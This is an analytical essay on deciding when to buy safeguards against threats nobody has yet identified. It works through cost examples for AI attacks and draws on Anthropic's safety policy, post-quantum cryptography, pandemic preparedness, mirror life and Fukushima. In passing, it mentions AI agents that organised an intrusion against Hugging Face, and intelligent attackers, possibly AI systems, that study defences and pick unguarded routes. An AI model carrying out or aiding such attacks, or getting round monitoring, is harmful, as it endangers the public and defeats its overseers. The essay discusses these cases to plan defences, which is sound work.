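Option value is what people gain from being able to decide later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the classic account of how it applies to irreversible decisions in 1974, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered planners who might build on a wild area. Planners who wait can still build if they learn that the building would be worth more, but once they build, they can't bring the wilderness back if they learn it was worth more than they thought. They should therefore sometimes wait even when building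 looks slightly better on average.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*. In their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a company that builds now makes $600 on average. A company that waits a year, and builds only if the price goes up, makes $773 on average. It misses a year of sales but never owns a factory that loses money.

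The company is better off waiting because it can't get its $1,600 back and because next year's price could change its decision. A developer that rents a monitoring service by the month can cancel it, so it risks little by starting now. A developer that would buy the same safeguard whatever researchers find has no reason to wait.

The same theory can favour acting early. In Arrow and Fisher's problem, building was the irreversible step, so waiting protected the wilderness. A developer considering publishing its model's weights is in a similar position, because publication can't be undone. The general safeguard is a harder case, because the buyer can't recover the $5 billion once it is spent and can't undo an attack that happens while it waits.

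### The running example over two years

Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% in each of the next two years, and nobody knows the route. The buyer pays for the general safeguard once, and it works for as long as the buyer has it. Researchers identify the route at the end of the first year with probability s. If they do, all the remaining danger comes from that route, so the buyer can add the targeted safeguard, which removes 80% of the remaining loss. The table gives average costs in billions of dollars.

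| | Buy now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the general safeguard | 5 | 0 |
| Expected loss in year one | 7 | 10 |
| Year two, if the route is known | 2.4 | 3 |
| Year two, if it is still unknown | 7 | 10 |

The 2.4 is the $1 billion price of the targeted safeguard plus 1% of the $140 billion in damage that would get past both safeguards. Without the general safeguard, $200 billion would get past, which makes 3. A buyer who waits and learns nothing doesn't buy the general safeguard in year two, because it would then cost $5 billion to save $3 billion. The totals are

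buy now: 5 + 7 + 2.4s + 7(1 − s) = 19 − 4.6s

wait: 10 + 3s + 10(1 − s) = 20 − 7s.

Waiting is cheaper when 2.4s is greater than 1, that is, when s is above about 42%. Both buyers benefit if researchers find the route, but the one who waited benefits more because the targeted safeguard has more damage left to prevent.

If the yearly chance of an attack is 3%, a buyer who waits and learns nothing will want the general safeguard in year two after all. The totals, in billions of dollars, become 47 − 15.8s for buying now and 56 − 19s for waiting. Even if researchers are certain to find the route (s = 1), buying now costs $31.2 billion and waiting costs $37 billion, so buying now costs less at every value of s.

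| Chance of an attack each year | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of learning the route is |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | Anything at all |
| 1.0% | Above 42% |
| 1.2% | Above 76% |
| 1.4% | Never high enough |
| 3.0% | Never high enough |

The chance of learning the route affects the decision only when the chance of an unlisted attack is between about 0.8% and 1.4%. Below that range, the general safeguard isn't worth buying even for two years, and above it, the first year is too dangerous to go through unprotected. Since the plausible range for an unlisted attack ran from 0.2% to 20%, a buyer will often gain more from better estimating the danger than from better estimating when the route will become clear.

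The result depends on how long the safeguard lasts. If new models made it useless after a year, it would again be worth buying now only if the yearly chance of an attack were above 1.7%. The result also depends on how the buyer learns the pathway. OpenAI learned exactly how its agents could organise an attack because they attacked Hugging Face. A buyer who expects to learn the pathway of a $1,000 billion attack from the attack itself shouldn't count that towards s.

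### Safeguards that take time to build

The calculation assumes that the targeted safeguard is ready as soon as somebody identifies the route. If the safeguard takes six months to build, the buyer spends half of the second year without it. With a 1% yearly chance of attack, waiting is then better only if s is above 83%. If building takes more than about seven months, waiting is never better.

More generally, a developer has to start building a safeguard before the warning comes if building it takes longer than the time between the warning and the attack. If the safeguard takes eighteen months to build and the warning will come six months before the attack, the developer must start a year before anyone can say what the attack is.

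But the buyer may not have to buy everything that early. It could hire the engineers, sign the contracts and rehearse the work, so that it can build the targeted safeguard quickly once the pathway is clear. If s is 50% and building takes six months, the best choice without preparation is to buy the general safeguard now, at an average total of $18.1 billion. If preparation made the targeted safeguard available at once, the buyer could wait instead, at an average of $16.5 billion. The preparation is worth up to $1.6 billion, more than the price of the targeted safeguard itself.

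If-then commitments are supposed to encourage this kind of preparation. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, reports that they have led to hiring and spending on security that he doesn't think would have happened otherwise. As METR's policy director, he has advised many companies on such policies. Managers who might have seen security as a minor concern realise that it could delay their next model.

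Early preparation is a heavier burden on small companies. Painter mentions a developer with about 30 employees that might have to stop its research and move all of them to security work. He would like somebody to make strong security much cheaper for such companies. If that is likely to happen soon, a small developer has another reason to wait.

### Anthropic's early preparation

Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its safety policy and led the policy's 2026 rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he compares the company's work towards ASL-3, the protections it activated in May 2025, with its preparation for the stricter ASL-4 and ASL-5.

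The best result came from the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) without a policy that called for it. Besides the research, engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and make them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints about blocked questions, decided which customers could have exemptions, and worked with partners that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms to get the same classifiers running there. These people reported to different managers and had other priorities. Organising all this in the weeks after a warning would have been hard.

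Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth so much effort, but he thinks some of what the company learned will help it defend against other kinds of misuse.

Anthropic expanded its security efforts, which he thinks was good, but concentrated on a few measures to stop thieves from copying model weights, especially a limit on how fast data can leave its computers. He considers that limit a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security should achieve. Some thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without the data limit.

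ASL-4 and ASL-5 went worse. People generally understood them to require protection against government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in that time unless the company paused development, perhaps for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was similar.

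On the lead-time argument, Anthropic should have started immediately, but nobody knew what to start on. Karnofsky describes a choice between long shots that would probably waste a lot of money and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. The urgency that had helped with ASL-3 disappeared.

He concludes that a goal should be ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running a 5K, which he would finish faster by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of goals that the staff responsible have said they can reach, and has dropped its commitment to pause if it falls short.

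This account comes from one insider defending a policy he had just rewritten, and nobody can check what Anthropic would have done without the old one. The classifiers also guarded against a listed threat, so their success is weak evidence about early spending on unlisted ones. The security work is a closer match, and Karnofsky's main worry about it is that it was too narrow. His advice about goals also has a limit, because a company that sets only two-year goals can meet them all and still be unprotected if safety requires something that takes five years. Karnofsky himself doesn't think voluntary policies can keep the risk low.

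### Replacing encryption before anyone breaks it

Cryptographers have argued about lead time for longer than AI developers have. Banks, websites and messaging apps depend on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and check each other's digital signatures. Most of it uses RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on mathematical problems that are meant to be too hard for ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one, but in 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published standards for methods it expects to withstand such a machine, mainly ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

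Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the question of when to switch to an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that the switch will take, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old method. There is a problem if

x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to switch to new encryption, and expects that in 15 years a quantum computer will be able to break its current encryption. Spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it when the computer arrives. Records the hospital sends in years 5 to 7 will still use the old encryption and will still need to be secret in year 15. To avoid this, the hospital should have started switching two years ago, because 10 years of secrecy plus 7 years of switching is 2 years more than the 15 it has.

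Mosca had quantum computers in mind, but z also shrinks if somebody finds a better way to break the old method on an ordinary computer. If z fell from 15 years to 5, spies who had recorded the hospital's traffic would be able to read records it sent up to five years ago while those records still needed to be secret, and switching to a new method could no longer protect them. For signatures that a computer checks once and never needs again, x is close to zero, so the hospital only has to finish switching within z years.

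Governments had allowed many years for the move to post-quantum cryptography. *NCSC sets out timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* (National Technology News) reports that British organisations should find out what they need to replace and make a plan by 2028, carry out the most important upgrades by 2031, and finish by 2035. In June 2026 President Trump signed two orders on quantum technology that were partly meant to protect existing infrastructure from quantum computers (Kelley, 2026, *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*).

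### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto notes that they did not identify the affected systems or say exactly what the discoveries were, and quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning "quite rare". The same day, eight technology companies backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

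Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and aren't affected. The companies named no algorithms. They are withholding their methods, have restricted access to the findings, and are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop similar attacks. They also brought forward the switch of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

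The official deadlines vary a lot. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's target and the NSA's rule for new purchases, which already existed. The dates for US agencies come from Matishak and Martin's account of the June order. Otto says more simply that the order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but in Matishak and Martin's account that matches only the deadline for the most important systems.

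| Who | What they must do or plan to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new US national security systems | Use quantum-resistant methods | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Switch their own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| Google | Switch its own systems | 2029 |
| US agencies, most important systems | Switch keys, then signatures | 2030 and 2031 |
| UK organisations | Finish the highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 |
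| US agencies, everything else | Finish | 2035 |

NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also called for urgent action, but in line with its existing timelines. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* confirms that the 2031 date hasn't changed.

### Deciding without knowing the attack

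Network operators had to work out what was wrong from hints in the NSA's advisory. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These curves protect most secure connections that haven't yet switched to newer methods. The NSA told operators to look for several methods it doesn't approve, and its description covers these curves but not RSA. It also accepted a widely available hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had previously advised against this hybrid, which suggests that it was in a hurry.

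Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA didn't say that any method on its list was broken, and that none of them was approved for national security systems anyway. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the discovery, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him telling people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Valsorda would let operators who can't yet use the new signatures fall back on a larger version of RSA for now, but that is less reassuring if Prince's warning should be taken literally.

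Still, Valsorda and Prince both want operators to move to the post-quantum standards, so an operator can begin without knowing who is right. Suppose a company has one group of systems that uses elliptic curves and another that uses RSA. Each group takes 12 months to switch, only one is in danger, and the details will come out in 3 months. If the company waits for the details, it will secure the endangered group in month 15. If it picks a group at random and starts now, it will secure the endangered group in month 12 if it guessed right, or in month 15 if it guessed wrong and moved to the other group when the details came out. Starting now is never slower, and the work on the other group isn't wasted because that group has to switch eventually too.

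A buyer considering the general safeguard against unlisted AI attacks is in a weaker position than the network operator. The buyer could spend $5 billion and later learn, when the route becomes known, that a $1 billion safeguard would have been enough, so much of the money would have been wasted. The network operator also knows of a remedy that the NSA, NIST and the companies that found the weaknesses all recommend, while nobody can give the AI buyer similar assurance that the general safeguard will remove 30% of the loss.

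Acting too quickly also has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades, and that people panic when they lack solid information. The NCSC recommends a "measured approach" for most users. The new methods could also turn out to have flaws. In the same week as the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a separate result that slightly weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but left it somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run. NIST assessed the result and remains confident in the standards.

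An operator can prepare for that possibility by making its cryptography easy to replace. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* recommends including this in the switch, because cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. The operator needs a record of where each method is used and a way to change it without rebuilding the system. It can then adopt ML-KEM this year and still replace it later. This costs a little more now but makes the decision easier to reverse, so the operator has less to gain from waiting.

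Waiting is also worth less if new information stops arriving. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has made the labs shut down their AI cryptography research and has proposed rules for future work. Anthropic and OpenAI emphasise that American labs aren't the only ones doing research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, a long shutdown would make defenders less likely to learn the attack pathway in time, while doing much less to reduce the chance of an attack.

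## Do general protections work against threats nobody planned for?

The running example assumes that the general safeguard removes 30% of the loss, but nobody has measured this for AI. The longest record of buying protection against unnamed threats comes from biosecurity, the effort to prevent or limit disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Governments have bought both targeted and general biosecurity safeguards, and some of the threats have since arrived.

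The record is easy to misread because a safeguard that worked against an unforeseen threat may have been general, or the threat may have happened to resemble one that the safeguard's builders had prepared for.

### Buying from a list

The United States has prepared for biological attacks largely by listing dangerous germs and toxins. Its select agent rules, which date from 1997, now cover about 60 of them. A laboratory that keeps one must register with the government, secure it and put its staff through FBI checks. The rules don't apply to unlisted germs, and the list can be slow to change. Officials added the SARS virus in 2012, nine years after it killed nearly 800 people worldwide.

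Government purchases of emergency medicines also follow a list of threats. After letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans in 2001, Congress created Project BioShield to guarantee a market for drugs and vaccines that ordinary customers would not buy. GAO's *Project BioShield Act* (2009) explains that the health department bases its buying priorities on the agents that the Department of Homeland Security has found to pose a material threat to the population. OpenAI similarly requires a plausible causal pathway before it tracks a danger, though under BioShield one department judges the threat and another buys the medicines.

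Congress set aside $5.593 billion for the first ten years of Project BioShield. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, the health department had committed about $3.3 billion in BioShield funds by 2014, for protection against anthrax, smallpox, botulism, radiation and nerve agents. It is hard to say whether this was good value. Nobody has since carried out a major attack with any of these in the United States, but that may be because the purchases deterred someone or because nobody was planning one.

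Getting onto the list didn't guarantee a product either. Homeland Security declared Ebola a material threat in 2006, but there was still no licensed vaccine when the disease killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016.

One BioShield purchase did help against a disease it wasn't bought for. The government had bought a modern smallpox vaccine, and in 2022 doctors used it in an outbreak of mpox, a related disease. Two doses prevented roughly two thirds of cases or more, depending on the study. The benefit was partly luck, since the vaccine would have done nothing against an unrelated virus. It was also smaller than it could have been, because nearly all of the roughly 20 million doses the country once held had expired.

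Spending on listed threats also left less money for more general protection. The New York Times reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade, anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the national medical stockpile's annual budget. While officials kept buying protection against anthrax, a threat that didn't materialize, they let the supply of N95 respirators run down. These masks filter out most airborne particles, so they help against almost any germ that people breathe in and would have worked against Covid-19. The stockpile had handed out about 85 million of them in the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. When Covid-19 arrived, it had about 12 million that hadn't expired.

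### Britain's plan for influenza

In 2019 many people thought Britain was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government had a single pandemic strategy, written in 2011 for influenza, and virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

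Officials had the numbers that a buyer of AI safeguards lacks. In 2018 they told the new health secretary that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% a year, based on three in the twentieth century, and that a reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people. Multiplying these gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year, more than ten times as many as on British roads. The government therefore had ample reason to spend on pandemics, but it still spent too little on things that would have helped with this one.

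The UK's 2017 risk register did have an entry for new infectious diseases such as SARS, as the statistician David Spiegelhalter points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry*. The entry's worst case was up to 100 deaths. By the end of 2023, more than 230,000 people in the UK had died with Covid-19 on their death certificates. A planner who underestimates a loss by a factor of 2,300 overestimates the break-even probability by the same factor, and will turn down almost any safeguard. In the running example, the chance of attack would have to be about 3,800% for the general safeguard to break even.

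Some experts doubt that Britain failed because its plan was too specific. Thomas House, a statistician who advised the government during the pandemic, thinks it makes little sense to say that Britain prepared for influenza rather than Covid, because planners never meant to treat every influenza pandemic as mild, and different coronaviruses call for different responses. Christophe Fraser, an epidemiologist at Oxford, thinks the plans were as unfit for influenza as for other viruses, because they didn't consider holding back the disease until a vaccine was ready.

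If Fraser is right, the plan was narrow mainly in the response it assumed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) gives the most relevant example, which is that Britain had no test, trace and isolate system that it could expand quickly in a large outbreak. Such a system would help against many infections, although it is more useful against a virus that spreads before people feel ill.

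Without it, the government fell back on lockdown. Lockdown works against nearly anything that passes between people, but it is very expensive. A government board later linked it to part of a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. Nobody had assessed those side effects beforehand. A society without cheaper general protections may end up hurriedly using the most general and expensive one.

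Hallett wants governments to identify a risk and build what they need to meet it, then look at what they can already do and work out how much risk is left. The second step resembles the Pentagon's capabilities-based planning, and it gives planners a way to address threats they can't identify.

South Korea did much better at first. By early February 2020 it had approved a commercial test for the virus, under emergency rules it adopted after an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015. Being able to approve tests quickly helps against many diseases, but South Korea was also lucky that the next epidemic resembled MERS.

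### Disease X

In February 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X" to its list of priorities for medical research. The name stands for a serious epidemic caused by a germ that isn't yet known to make people ill. The entry was a placeholder, like the one an AI buyer adds for unlisted attacks, and the WHO meant it to steer money towards tools that could be adapted quickly.

Less than two years later, Covid-19 appeared. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) counts it as a Disease X, but the WHO's list also named SARS and MERS, which are caused by close relatives of the Covid virus. A researcher who read "SARS" as "coronaviruses that infect the lungs" had been warned about a disease like Covid-19. As with the Hugging Face intrusion, whether the threat was listed depends on how broadly one reads the entries.

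Vaccine makers responded quickly to COVID-19. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. By 13 January, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of a vaccine, and the first volunteer received it 63 days later, on 16 March. The vaccine used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make a piece of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Makers can target a different virus by changing the instructions while keeping most of the manufacturing process. In large trials, the Moderna vaccine and a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech each prevented about 95% of cases.

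This is the best example of a general safeguard working, but some of the preparation was less general than it looks. Researchers had already learned from MERS which protein to copy and how to hold it in the right shape, and the team at the National Institutes of Health had been working with Moderna on a MERS vaccine. HIV's genetic sequence has been known since 1985, but nobody has a vaccine for it, with mRNA or anything else, because nobody has found a target that reliably produces protection. If Disease X had behaved like HIV, the same technology would probably have led to a quick trial of a vaccine that didn't work.

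Before the pandemic, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund started in 2017, chose three adaptable vaccine technologies explicitly to prepare for Disease X.

| Developer | CEPI's award, up to | What happened with Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial College London | $8.4 million | Dropped its vaccine before large trials |
| University of Queensland | $10.6 million | Stopped in December 2020, because volunteers falsely tested positive for HIV |
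| CureVac | $34 million | Prevented 48% of cases in a large trial, then withdrew |

None of the three produced an approved vaccine in time to matter. CureVac's also used mRNA, so even the most successful technology wasn't enough by itself. CEPI's earlier funding for work on a MERS vaccine at Oxford was more useful, because the Oxford team adapted the same technology into one of the most widely used Covid vaccines.

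The general approach succeeded because many groups tried it. If each technology had an independent one-in-four chance of working, three would give a 58% chance of at least one success, and ten would give 94%. Judging general protection by Moderna alone would therefore overstate how well it works, while judging it by CEPI's three would understate it.

The vaccines also came too late for the more than 300,000 Americans who had died of Covid-19 by the time US regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine in December 2020. Testing took most of the eleven months. The American government spent over $10 billion on speeding up vaccines and building supply before it knew which would succeed. The earlier investment in flexible technology cost far less, but would have achieved little without the emergency money.

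Since then, researchers have tried to prepare for whole families of viruses by studying one or two members of each family thoroughly, so that a vaccine for a new relative can start from a tested design. In 2024 a WHO group of more than 200 scientists reviewed 1,652 germs, covering 28 virus families and one group of bacteria. Preparing by family is a compromise between preparing only for listed threats and preparing without specifying any threat. It will fail if the next threat comes from an unstudied family, but there are far fewer families than viruses to study.

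### False alarms

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new influenza virus that seemed to be related to the 1918 pandemic virus. Up to 230 soldiers had caught it. President Ford announced a $135 million programme to vaccinate every American, and more than 40 million people got the vaccine that autumn. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill. The vaccine probably caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred in total.

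The vaccine was a targeted safeguard against one identified virus, so this story doesn't count against general precautions, although people sometimes use it that way. The absence of a pandemic also doesn't prove that buying the vaccine was a mistake. If a pandemic would have cost $10 billion in 1976 dollars and the vaccine would have prevented half of that, the purchase broke even at a 2.7% chance of a pandemic. British officials later put the chance in an ordinary year at 3%, and 1976 was not an ordinary year, because a new virus had just spread through an army camp.

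The clearer mistake was to give people the vaccine so soon. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Officials could have made it, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread anywhere else. That would have cost nearly as much money and delayed vaccination if the pandemic had come, but nobody would have been paralysed by a vaccine they didn't need. A developer could similarly build a system that can cut off dangerous customers, and switch on its most disruptive settings only when there is a sign of trouble.

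BioWatch is a worse case. Since 2003, this American programme has filtered air in cities around the country, and technicians have tested the filters in laboratories for a short list of germs. It had cost about $1 billion by 2012, when the Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that an automated replacement would cost another $3.1 billion over its first five years. The government cancelled the replacement in 2014. WGCU (2015), an American public radio station, reported that the existing system had a budget of $87 million a year and produced 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014, about one a month.

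Most of the 149 false alarms came from harmless relatives of the germ that causes rabbit fever, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). Alarms threatened to disrupt a Super Bowl and a party convention. In each case the newspaper describes, health officials decided to ignore the alert, sometimes after hours of argument. They were probably right to, because with no real alarms among the 149, the rule of three suggests that at most about 2% of alarms are real. But officials who have learned to ignore alarms won't get much protection from them in an attack.

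GAO, the US government's audit office, found that tests of BioWatch had too many limitations to show how well it could detect attacks of a given type and size. The buyer therefore lacks the most basic figure in the break-even formula, the share of the loss that early warning would prevent. If early warning prevented 10% of the loss from a $100 billion attack, the $87 million would be worth paying if the yearly chance of such an attack were at least about 0.9%. If it prevented only 1%, that chance would have to be nearly 9%.

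BioWatch covers whole cities, but it is another targeted safeguard because a germ outside its list would go unnoticed. Scientists can now look for unlisted germs by metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with what is already known. A laboratory in Shanghai identified the Covid virus this way. It received a patient's sample on 3 January 2020 and had a nearly complete sequence two days later, without having to guess what to look for.

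That general method worked on a patient who was already in hospital with pneumonia. Scanning a whole city's air or sewage for anything unusual is much harder, because both contain so many unusual but harmless things. A system that raised a false alarm every month while looking for a few germs might raise many more while looking for all of them. Anthropic's plan to search its records for any suspicious behaviour has the same difficulty. Anthropic needs enough staff to investigate the odd but innocent behaviour the search finds, or they will start to ignore the findings.

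### Restraint over mirror life

Scientists have called for restraint on mirror life long before anyone could misuse it. Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known organisms. It could be ten to thirty years away, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, including some who had worked towards creating mirror life, argued that nobody should create it unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

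One fear is that mirror bacteria could escape nearly every general defence at once. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems, most antibiotics and the natural predators of bacteria all recognise molecules of the usual handedness, whereas mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of those molecules. The WHO thinks that doctors could develop new treatments for people, though with great difficulty, but that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

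In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should act before the first mirror organism exists. They expect few reliable warning signs, so a rule that takes effect only once a capability appears would come too late. They see medical defences as only a limited backup.

By late 2026, restraint was widespread but mostly voluntary. Ireland (2026) reported in July, in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, that no research group was known to be trying to make mirror organisms. Several American funders had refused to pay for such work. A UNESCO committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium, but in February Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, found no sign of one. Scientists disagreed about how much related research to restrict, since mirror-image molecules could make good medicines. In October the European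 Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism still treated where to stop as an open question in its briefing *Advances and risks in mirror life research*.

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington compared it to "banning the transistor" over fears of cybercrime thirty years later. He expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with ordinary ones. In April 2026, MIT Technology Review's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* quoted Ting Zhu, a leading researcher in mirror molecules, who considers whole mirror organisms far beyond present science. A modelling study described in Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* suggests that such organisms would struggle to find enough food in the wild.

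Experiments could settle part of this dispute fairly cheaply. Computer simulations suggest that few antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria could evade immune systems is weaker. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test immune evasion with experiments that wouldn't bring anyone closer to making the organisms.

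This case offers some encouragement to people who want AI developers to act on capabilities alone, because the scientists asked for restraint without naming an attacker. But their technical report of almost 300 pages described how the harm would happen, and there is no such report for an AI system with no known dangerous use. Society also gives up little by not creating mirror life. The WHO sees few likely benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, and chemists may be able to make the useful molecules without it. AI developers and their customers lose far more when a powerful model is withheld.

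### Portable pumps for nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers traditionally designed plants to survive a list of accidents, each with a stated severity, such as an earthquake of a certain strength or the break of a large pipe. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, they planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that struck on 11 March 2011 was about 14 metres high. It flooded most of the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down because their operators couldn't keep them cool.

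One generator kept running and helped save the plant's other two fuelled reactors. It was cooled by air rather than seawater and stood in a separate building on higher ground. The same water could reach nearly all of the lost generators or the equipment they depended on, so they were not the separate layers of protection they had appeared to be.

After Fukushima, American regulators asked nuclear plants to reconsider their flood and earthquake risks. In 2012 they also ordered every plant to prepare for losing its power and normal cooling, whatever the cause. Plants bought portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables, and stored them where a single disaster would be unlikely to destroy them all. Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, can send more equipment to any plant within 24 hours. The industry says it has spent more than $4 billion on safety improvements since Fukushima, or roughly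 $40 million per reactor, and this equipment accounted for a large part of that.

The equipment's buyers didn't have to know whether a flood, a storm or something unimagined would cut the power, because they knew that a reactor without cooling overheats. Many causes lead to the same few physical problems, so a pump can be useful whichever one occurs. But it would do nothing about an accident that began with, say, an explosion inside the reactor.

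No American plant has since faced a disaster like Fukushima's, so nobody knows how well this would work. Staff can at least practise connecting a pump in the dark and check that it delivers enough water. A general safeguard is much easier to test when its buyer can name the function it must protect.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers can borrow that approach. They may not know how an attack would begin, but they know some things many attacks would need, such as access to a capable model, and some things people would need afterwards, such as working hospitals. A developer can rehearse withdrawing a model within minutes, and a hospital can rehearse treating patients without its computers. Both can measure the results without knowing who the attacker is or what they want.

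Unlike doctors, who cannot recall a virus, developers can withdraw a model as long as they still control its weights.

The experience with virus families is harder to apply to AI. Related viruses share features because they have a common ancestor, so a vaccine designed for MERS gave researchers a good start on one for Covid-19. Attacks that use AI have no common ancestry. Some may share steps, such as breaking into a network, but a defender can't assume that the next attack will share the features that a defense against a studied attack depends on.

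Developing a defence after an AI attack begins may also take too long. It may work against a slow campaign of fraud but not a fast one. Moderna took 63 days to give its vaccine to the first volunteer, which was exceptionally quick for a vaccine, but AI agents can make a lot of progress in a few hours, as they did before the Hugging Face intrusion.

The most important difference is that an intelligent attacker, whether a person or an AI system, can study the defences. Such an attacker could wait until the spare pumps are away for repair, which a tsunami can't do. Viruses do adapt, and by April 2021 new variants had made one of the first antibody drugs for Covid-19 so unreliable that American regulators withdrew its authorisation. But a virus can't read a government's pandemic plan before it spreads.

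The 30% loss reduction in the running example may not hold against attackers who choose their route. Suppose the general safeguard removes 60% of the loss on half of all routes and nothing on the other half. Against a natural hazard, which takes a route at random, it removes 30% on average and breaks even at a probability of 1.7%. Now suppose half of the attackers find out which routes are unguarded and use those, while the rest still choose at random. The safeguard then removes only 15% on average, and its break-even probability doubles to 3.3%. A safeguard at the same price that removed 20% on every route would break even at 2.5% in both cases, which makes it worse against the natural hazard but better against these attackers.

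Attackers who switch to an unguarded route will do less damage if that route is slower, more expensive or more likely to fail, and that reduction is a benefit of the safeguard. Targeted safeguards are even easier to evade than general ones, because an attacker only has to leave the single route that each one blocks. If half of the attackers moved to another route and did just as much damage there, the targeted safeguard in the running example would save only $2 billion on average instead of $4 billion. Adaptation is therefore a reason both to have some general protection and to doubt the figures that people give for it.

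Even against attackers who never adapt, a general safeguard may protect less against each threat than one made for that threat. Suppose a developer has $5 billion to spend and a list of five unprotected routes, each with a 0.5% chance of attack. Five targeted safeguards would save $20 billion on average. A general safeguard would save $7.5 billion against those routes, so it would be the better purchase only if the chance of an unlisted attack were above about 4.2%. A developer that hasn't yet blocked the routes it knows about should usually do that first.

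## Who has to prove what, and who pays?

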